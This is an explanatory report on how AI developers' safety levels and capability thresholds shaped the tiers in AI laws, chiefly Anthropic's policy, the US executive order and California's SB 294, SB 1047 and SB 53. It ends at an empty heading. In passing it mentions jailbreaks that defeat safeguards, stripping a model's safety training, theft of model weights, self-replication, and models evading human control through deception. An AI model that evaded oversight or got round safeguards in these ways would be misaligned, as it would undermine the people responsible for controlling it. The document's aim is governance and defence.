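# How developers' AI safety levels have influenced the tiers in AI legislation

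## What is an AI safety level, and what is a tier in a law?

An AI safety level is a set of safeguards that a company promises to apply once one of its AI models shows a particular dangerous ability. The term comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published the first scheme of this kind in September 2023. Such schemes are usually called safety frameworks, and other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have since written their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve safety frameworks.

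Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Each company writes its own framework, tests its own models against it and can amend it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that put duties on frontier developers, and several of those duties resemble parts of the companies' frameworks. A company's framework bases the strictness of its safeguards on what a model can do, whereas most of the laws sort models and developers by how much computation went into training the model, or by how much money the developer earns or spends.

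### From a capability to a safeguard

Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous biological materials. In its first policy, ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2. These might give out weapons-related information, but too unreliably to be of practical use. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

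The analogy with biology stopped holding beyond that point, because the germs that call for the highest biosafety level already exist, whereas nobody had built a model that would need ASL-4. So Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training its first ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause whenever it became able to build stronger models before it was able to guard them.

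In that first version, "ASL-3" could mean either the safeguards or the model that needed them. In October 2024, Anthropic began using "ASL" only for a set of safeguards and called the dangerous ability that required them a "capability threshold". This was a drafting change, but it separated the trigger from the response, and a lawmaker can adopt either one without the other.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company rewrote in February 2026. That version begins with capability thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for the automation of AI research. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. It reaches the lower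 research threshold if it can do all the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

Each threshold has its own safeguards. CBRN-3 calls for the ASL-3 standard in both deployment (preventing misuse of the model) and security (preventing its theft). The junior-researcher threshold calls for the ASL-3 standard only in security, plus a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. Cyberattack had no threshold. Anthropic kept it on a watch list because it did not yet know where to set one or what it should require.

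The next step is testing. Anthropic runs a full round of tests when a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. That means either six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques, or a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines the computation spent on training with gains from better algorithms. Anthropic's scheme therefore also uses compute, but to decide when to run the full tests, and the results determine which safeguards apply.

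The testers work on versions of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might steal the model and remove that training, or find a prompt that gets around it. They have to map the most likely routes to serious harm, run experiments on them, and estimate how much better the model might do by the next round of testing. If the staff cannot show that a model is well below a threshold, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it.

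The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for seeing that the company follows the policy, make that decision. They read a Capability Report on the model and, where stricter safeguards apply, a Safeguards Report on whether those safeguards are good enough. If they decide to go ahead, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Outside experts may comment, but they have no veto under the policy.

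If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use a stopgap that offers the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a subject. Failing that, it must withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the gap is in security. It also may not train another model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard is in place. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its protections if a rival is about to cross a threshold without comparable ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic's share of the added risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger openly and press the US government to act. A firm subject to a statute could not write itself such an exception.

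### The move to ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed at ASL-2 but improved enough on weapons-related tasks that Anthropic started preparing for ASL-3.

Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes one test of whether the new model helps people plan a biological attack. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing by the control score gives an "uplift" of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and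 2.53 times for Opus 4. By Anthropic's analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and five times or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 therefore fell below the lower threshold, but Anthropic still declined to clear it because the result was too close. That decision seems right given the size of the trial. The control group's score had a margin of 13 points either way. If the Opus 4 score stayed the same, the uplift would be about 1.7 with the control score at the top of its margin and about 5.3, above both thresholds, with it at the bottom. Reassuringly, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

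Other tests gave reason for caution. On two long virology exercises that the model did on its own, a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and a score above 80% would have counted as crossing the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists saw substantially more risk at certain steps toward a weapon, though the model also made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on the first virology exercise, above the rule-out line, but Anthropic cleared it for ASL-2 based on the evidence as a whole. The scores informed both decisions, but people at the company made the final judgment, and they raised Opus 4 a level even though one of its results was below a numerical threshold.

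Most of the new deployment measures were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main defense was a set of additional AI models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and watched online forums for new ones. It counted more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorize access to the model's weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights make a very large file, this limit would slow a thief down and give the company a better chance of noticing the theft.

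ASL-3 security covers attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by state programs that specifically target Anthropic. In the same month, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from its scope. When the company released Opus 4, it had not concluded that the model needed ASL-3 protections. It applied them because it could not rule out the need, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2.

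### The same pattern under other names

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. This closely resembles Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, although OpenAI measures the help against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic against those of 2023. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and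 a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI reached its upper threshold in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. As with Opus 4, uncertainty about the model's capabilities was enough to trigger safeguards.

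Google DeepMind's framework, which dates from May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a summary in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, describes the same sequence of testing how close a model is to a level and then applying mitigations. In April 2026 the company added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. Frontier Risk's newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the addition an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Much the same is true of the Anthropic and OpenAI schemes, where executives make the final decision.

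### The parts of a legal tier

A tier in a law is a group of models or developers subject to the same duties, such as publishing a safety framework, testing models, reporting accidents or securing weights. A coverage trigger is the test for whether a model or developer is subject to any duties at all. A law may also have an escalation trigger, which is the test for when a covered model needs stricter safeguards. Someone must have the authority to decide that a trigger has been met.

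Anthropic's policy hardly needs a coverage trigger, because it applies to whatever Anthropic builds. Nearly all of its rules concern escalation. A legislature, by contrast, has to pick out the few firms it means to regulate from a whole industry, most of which is harmless for these purposes. A law can also have a coverage trigger but no escalation trigger, in which case every covered developer owes the same duties however capable its models become.

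The Opus 4 case shows why it matters who interprets a test result. Anthropic's executives judged 2.53 too close to 2.8. Executives at another company, with a launch date to meet, could have judged the same result a pass. A law that used such a test would have to specify who decides: the developer, a regulator, an independent evaluator or, in the end, a judge.

A count of computation leaves less room for interpretation. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Two thresholds recur in the legal texts, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, meaning a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros. They apply to the total over the whole of training, regardless of how fast the machines run. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need some 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, which is why developers train on many thousands of chips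 at once.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which developers had to notify the government and share their test results.

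### Three kinds of threshold

Governments and companies often mean different things by "threshold". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sorted thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model, like CBRN-3. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation.

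Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But how much harm follows from a capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Computation is a less direct indicator of risk than capability, since it predicts harm only through the capabilities it tends to produce. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and computation a very imperfect one. However, computation is the easiest of the three to measure, and risk is the hardest. A developer can forecast a model's training computation before training starts, while measuring capabilities takes careful testing, and nobody can yet estimate the risk itself reliably.

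They therefore give each type of threshold a different role. Compute should serve as an initial filter that picks out models worth a closer look. Capability should be the main trigger for extra safeguards. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for such decisions, but for now they should mostly help set the capability thresholds. Without that help, a company may set its thresholds for cyberattacks and bioweapons at very different levels of danger without noticing. They add that regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it.

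If they are right, a compute count is a sensible coverage trigger but a poor escalation trigger. Anthropic's use of effective compute to schedule its tests fits that advice. They thought the EU Act and the US order did too, because both used compute mainly to single out models for scrutiny. When they wrote, no regulator had adopted a capability threshold.

A frontier developer may now have to work with both safety levels and legal tiers. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions and a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the compliance document depends on the compute thresholds in law, while the Preparedness Framework does not. The practices overlap, but they apply under different conditions. A legislature can likewise take the duties in a safety-level scheme (testing, a published framework and security measures)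 and make them apply at a threshold set in FLOP or money. How much have lawmakers taken from the companies' schemes, and why have they so often not adopted the conditions that trigger the duties?

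## How did company safety levels reach government policy?

Two ideas about dangerous AI models had entered government policy by the end of October 2023. The first, that developers should decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, was in British guidance. The second, that governments should monitor any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, was in a US executive order. A California senator had already combined the two in a bill he unveiled in September.

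### What would count as influence

A law can resemble a company's policy without being based on it. Lawmakers and the company may have listened to the same advisers, or they may have independently reached the same obvious idea, such as testing a product before selling it.

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a company's safety levels influenced a law. Shared wording is strong evidence if the words are unusual. Statements by the law's drafters also help, although a politician trying to pass a bill has reason to describe it as something companies already do. The order of events can rule out influence but cannot establish it. Anyone who worked on both the company's policy and the law could have brought ideas from one to the other. A claim of influence needs at least two of these kinds of evidence and should specify whether lawmakers took the duties, the capability thresholds or both.

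### Responsible scaling at Bletchley and Seoul

Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt a responsible scaling policy, but the idea came from elsewhere. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive credited the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. A week after Anthropic released its policy, ARC's evaluations team (then ARC Evals, now METR) published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The proposal has the same core as Anthropic's policy: capability limits, matching protections, tests for warning signs, and a pause if the protections fall behind. It also includes outside checks on whether developers keep their word.

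METR wrote the proposal for companies, not policymakers. It expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and saw them as practice for later rules based on evaluations, in which outsiders would probably demand more of developers than developers had demanded of themselves. METR revised the proposal a month later because readers worried that it presented voluntary commitments as a good substitute for regulation.

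Officials were already using the phrase. METR said it had been consulting several parties about these policies, and in a footnote it cited a press release from a California state senator, a speech by UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and an Anthropic blog post.

In September 2023, Donelan asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They did so on October 27, the same day the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. Its list of nine practices begins with "responsible capability scaling". A developer following this practice would set thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or release if the safeguards were not ready. The guide uses the term "risk thresholds" but ties them to dangerous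 capabilities, which it describes as the key driver of risk. It recommends tests specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company would also tell the relevant authority when a model reached a threshold, and report again before releasing it. The government presented all of these practices as optional.

The evidence of influence is good here. The government's name for the practice is nearly the same as Anthropic's, and its guide appeared more than five weeks after Anthropic's policy. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* notes that several companies were already using the practice. Anthropic's reply to the government's request, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes the company's safety levels under the government's heading.

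At Bletchley on November 1, Amodei described safety policies like Anthropic's to the assembled governments as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want anyone to write Anthropic's policy into law word for word, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed. He argued that companies should improve on it and that governments should turn the best parts of each company's version into testing and auditing regimes.

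The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced something closer to a common standard. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic counted more than 16 signatories by then. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it was not to develop or deploy the model. The thresholds could refer to capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting where people would use the model. Governments had therefore endorsed the structure of a safety-level scheme, but each company still chose its own thresholds, and the commitments were not legally binding.

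### Where 10²⁶ came from

The compute threshold has a different origin. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for safety standards, registration and possibly licenses for frontier models. They defined a frontier model by its potential for dangerous capabilities. That definition is hard to use in a rule about development, which has to apply before there is a model to test.

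The simplest option Anderljung and colleagues considered was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. This kind of threshold is easy to measure and forecast. It also tends to cover developers who can afford to comply, since that much computation would have cost roughly $100 million or more. Its main weakness is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a growing number of dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it over time by a formula, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also considered covering only models likely to outperform the best model already known to be safe, but thought this would be hard to judge in advance. They made no firm recommendation.

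The paper also proposed using the same number as a blanket exemption. Models below 10²⁶ would fall outside the rules, so small and academic developers would not need to worry about them. The proposal did not imply that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶, which was a convenient round number that no model had yet reached. The paper held that no broadly capable model of the time had sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

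Others wanted compute thresholds too. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists several proposals from 2023, including a national registry of large models, which Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed in July, and a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to check who was renting large amounts of computing power. Hadfield also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, as did people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to the paper they did not all endorse every claim. Company staff therefore helped develop the compute threshold as well as the safety levels.

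### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before Amodei spoke at Bletchley. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" by what it can do (Federal Register, 2023). It covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model with safeguards against misuse still meets the definition, much as Anthropic's testers set aside a model's safety training.

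The order gives three examples of such tasks, and all three have close counterparts in the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues listed "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order lists "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both also list powerful cyberattacks and helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. The paper's remaining example, personalized disinformation, is not on the order's list.

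Although this definition expressed the drafters' concern in terms of capability, the order used separate technical conditions to decide which developers had to report. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set those conditions and supplied interim ones, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls the interim conditions a placeholder and points out that they made computation the only test for general-purpose models.

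Developers above the order's threshold had to report their training plans and security measures as well as their test results. Until official testing guidance was ready, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. ARC Evals was particularly interested in self-replication, and METR noted that several companies had already promised to test for it in commitments the White House announced. In the terms used for safety levels, the order had a coverage trigger but no escalation trigger, so a worrying result did not require further safeguards. A company whose model failed every test only had to report the results and describe any measures it had taken.

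The number and the distinctive wording both appear in a paper from three months earlier, so the drafters very likely used that paper or a source close to it. It is less clear who supplied the number. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, accused the research organization RAND of having an outsized role in writing it. According to the letter, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting, while a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz had a political case to make, but Matheny's acknowledgment establishes that outside researchers took part. It does not connect RAND to 10²⁶ in particular.

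The order lasted less than 15 months. A new order rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) had described 10²⁶ operations as the federal reporting threshold and a possible trigger for stricter rules in California, though it wrongly gave the figure as operations per second. California's governor vetoed that bill, but the state used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, training compute is now the most common way for laws to define a frontier model.

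### The bill that combined them

Both ideas appeared in a California bill before Biden signed his order. In September 2023, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, unveiled SB 294, an "intent bill" that could not become law that year and served to gather comments on a proposal. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* explained that the bill would require AI labs to "practice responsible scaling". Labs would disclose which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs of danger, and under what conditions they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capacities to a model. These disclosures are close to the parts of METR's proposal. However, the requirements would apply based on how much computing power was used to develop and train the model.

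Christiano is a direct link between company safety policies and Wiener's bill. METR credits him with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies. Wiener's office consulted ARC on the bill, and the press release quotes Christiano supporting a requirement that labs have such policies.

*TIME* reported on SB 294 on September 13, six days before Anthropic published its safety levels, so Anthropic's published policy cannot have been the model for the bill. ARC, the nonprofit that advised both sides, is the more likely source for the bill and the policy. Some of what looks like a company's influence on legislation may therefore be ARC's influence.

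SB 294, the first bill to draw on responsible scaling, already based its coverage on computation, while the companies' own plans dealt with dangerous capabilities. This also complicates the idea that lawmakers began with capability thresholds and later weakened them.

Wiener later acknowledged both sources when he promoted SB 1047, the successor to SB 294. He said the bill drew heavily on Biden's order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. He told NPR (2024) that the large labs had already committed to safety testing and that the bill simply asked them to do it. Both remarks served his purpose by making the bill sound less radical, but they also fit what SB 294 had already proposed.

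### Did the frameworks shape the later laws?

Anthropic says its policy worked partly as it had hoped. When it announced the February 2026 rewrite, the company said it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". It said the principles behind the companies' voluntary standards had helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, all of which ask developers to publish safety frameworks.

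Anthropic has an interest in this claim. It made the claim in the announcement that loosened its policy, when evidence of past success was useful to it, and a law that requires a framework adds little burden for a company that already has one. Its account of what failed is easier to believe. Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a capability threshold would persuade governments to act, but it found that the thresholds were too ambiguous to make a strong public case and that governments acted slowly. Anthropic is therefore claiming success for the duty to publish a framework, not for the use of capability levels as legal triggers.

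Williams and Freund go further in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They describe company frameworks as a foundation for the same two state laws and the EU AI Act, but offer no drafting history or comparison of texts to support this. GovAI is also close to the debate, since its researchers have long proposed rules of this kind. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how to turn each of the UK's nine practices, headed by responsible capability scaling, into a legal requirement. They advised starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding specific rules as regulators learned more. Their chapter shows one way a company practice could become a legislative proposal, but not that the drafters of any of these laws relied on it.

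In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who drafted SB 53, attributes the law's main requirements, including the publication of safety protocols, to a working group of AI experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. Company frameworks could have influenced the law through that group, but neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund document such an influence.

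## What did California's vetoed SB 1047 take from safety levels?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to turn the ideas of SB 294 into law. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write and follow a plan much like a company's safety framework. In early versions, a developer could avoid most of the duties by showing that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Legislators removed that exemption in June 2024, leaving computation and cost as the only tests of which models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it relied on those two measures.

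### Capability in the first version

Wiener introduced the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on February 7, 2024. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. To allow for improvements in algorithms, it also covered any model likely to perform about as well on the benchmarks developers commonly use to compare models.

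SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from Biden's executive order. According to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Wiener argued that the largest models to date had used only about 10²⁵ operations, and that safety tests suggested they were not yet hazardous but showed warning signs. He concluded that it would be prudent to test models beyond 10²⁶ before releasing them. Compute was meant to determine when testing began, which is the role that Koessler and colleagues thought it suited.

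The bill would have required developers to test for a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable any of several very large harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and $500 million in damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. An ability counted only if the harm would be much harder to cause without such a model. This included abilities that emerged only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out.

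Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can help someone do. The bill's definition was harder to test because it depended on how much damage would follow. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that developers would find it extremely difficult to assess a $500 million threshold in preliminary testing.

The bill would have required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer could make the determination before training if the model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be harmless. Otherwise, it could train the model under the bill's safeguards, test it, and try again.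 A positive determination would have exempted the developer from the main safety duties.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have owed the full duties only if its model was above the compute or performance line and the developer could not rule out a hazardous capability. As in Anthropic's policy, the burden of proof was on the developer. However, the bill had no further level for still more dangerous models.

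Under the bill, the developer made the determination itself and certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. An honest mistake was excusable if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. The bill did not excuse relying on an unreasonable determination, such as one that overlooked a foreseeable danger another company had already found in a comparable model. The company would decide first, and a court could later review whether its decision had been reasonable, which was a workable answer to the problem of who interprets a test result.

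### The protocol and the company frameworks

A developer that could not make the determination had to adopt a "safety and security protocol". This is the part of SB 1047 that most resembles a company's safety framework. The protocol had to:

- name the tests, and the results, that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety;
- explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards;
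- set out the conditions for shutting the model down completely;
- describe how the developer could amend the protocol.

The bill would also have required the developer to protect the model's weights from theft, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year. It would have barred the developer from starting training while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Nearly all of these requirements have counterparts in Anthropic's policy or METR's 2023 proposal, including the safety margin and the refusal to proceed without adequate protection.

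The bill went further than the companies on enforcement. It would have required each developer to send its protocol to the state, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and a senior executive to certify compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations.

The evidence that developers' safety frameworks influenced SB 1047's duties is strong. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". He had a reason to say so, since he was answering the charge that the bill would hurt innovation. But Anthropic (2024), which was in a position to know, agreed. Its letter of July 23, 2024 described the protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks of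 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Magic. The evidence that the companies also inspired the capability exemption is weaker, because it rests on resemblance alone.

### How capability left the coverage trigger

The similar-performance clause changed first. By March 20, it covered models trained with enough computation that they could be expected to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This tied the clause to computation again, but the amount needed would fall as algorithms improved, so the bill would have covered smaller training runs over time.

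The Judiciary Committee, which was broadly sympathetic to the bill, complained that the clause left unclear who would choose the benchmarks. A coalition of opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also objected to equating a model's size with its risk, since a smaller model might be more dangerous than a larger one. Wiener promised to clarify the definition.

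The April 16 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". A developer no longer had to consider before training whether its model qualified, but it could choose to claim the exemption. The substance of the test stayed the same.

The California Legislature's June 5 version of the bill deleted the similar-performance clause, most likely because of the complaints about vagueness. A covered model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average market prices. Wiener explained the added cost test in Transformer's *Wiener*, a newsletter report on the change, by saying, "We're not looking to cover startups." The test was therefore about which companies should bear the burden and had little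 to do with which models were dangerous.

It also meant that the bill would cover fewer models as chips got cheaper, whereas the earlier version would have covered more as algorithms improved. If the price of computing power halves, a developer can do twice as much training before reaching $100 million. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger TheZvi, cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations might already cost only $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. At the lower figure, a model could reach 10²⁶ operations and still fall below the $100 million threshold, so the cost test would have determined which models were covered from the start.

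The exemption was removed two weeks later. In its analysis for a hearing on June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing it for two reasons. One was the practical problem that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". The committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model without training it, and supposedly could not train it without the exemption.

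The Chamber was wrong, because a developer without a determination could still train its model if it put the safeguards in place first. The Judiciary Committee had made this point in April in response to the same argument. The complaint also applied only to exemptions claimed before training. A developer could instead claim the exemption after testing the finished model, which is much closer to how Anthropic assigns a safety level. The committee could have kept the exemption after testing and dropped the one before training.

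Second, the committee argued on principle that the bill assumed advanced models were inherently risky above a certain amount of computation, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. This differs from the earlier drafts, which left testing to settle whether a model above the compute threshold was risky. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. That seems right for a large model that is plainly harmless. But a developer with a valuable product would have had every incentive to find that its model qualified for the exemption, and duties without exemptions avoid that problem.

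The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". This was mostly a change of wording, since the bill had defined the old term as the ability to cause one of the listed harms. The working standard became whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such a harm, which is an unquantified risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense.

To keep the bill's coverage current, the committee let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027, based on scientific evidence about which models were most dangerous. Evidence about capability could therefore affect which models were covered, but only if the division used it to set a new compute threshold. The division could not change the $100 million cost threshold, and the committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to act if cheaper models turned out to be dangerous.

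According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the August version of the bill still required developers to assess whether a covered model was capable of causing or enabling a critical harm before they used or released it. They then had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A bad test result could therefore still lead to stricter safeguards, though developers were no longer exempt from the bill if their models tested well.

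### What the developers wanted

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. It wanted the bill to require every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to publish a protocol, but to let the developer decide what the protocol contained. The state would punish false statements about the protocol. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the protocol's quality in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

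Anthropic, which had invented AI safety levels, asked the state not to prescribe anything like them, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. As evidence, it said that its executives had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

It also did not ask for capability to be part of the test for coverage again. It accepted 10²⁶ operations and $100 million as the starting point, and proposed that an existing state agency be able to *raise* the threshold as people learned more about the risks. For developers who modify someone else's model, it proposed another monetary test of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

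The legislature partly accepted Anthropic's requests. The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that they also added a $10 million floor for modified models. But some of the division's powers went to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding rules for auditors. Developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days.

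On August 21, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) praised the thresholds for focusing on models that took substantial resources to develop and largely sparing smaller companies. Much like Wiener, it defended the thresholds as a way to distribute the burden. Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 the following year, when it endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, and complained of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

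OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) also lists Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the technology giants that the bill had stirred up. OpenAI argued in August that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. These objections would have applied equally to a state law with a capability trigger, so changing the trigger would probably not have won over either company.

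### What Newsom objected to

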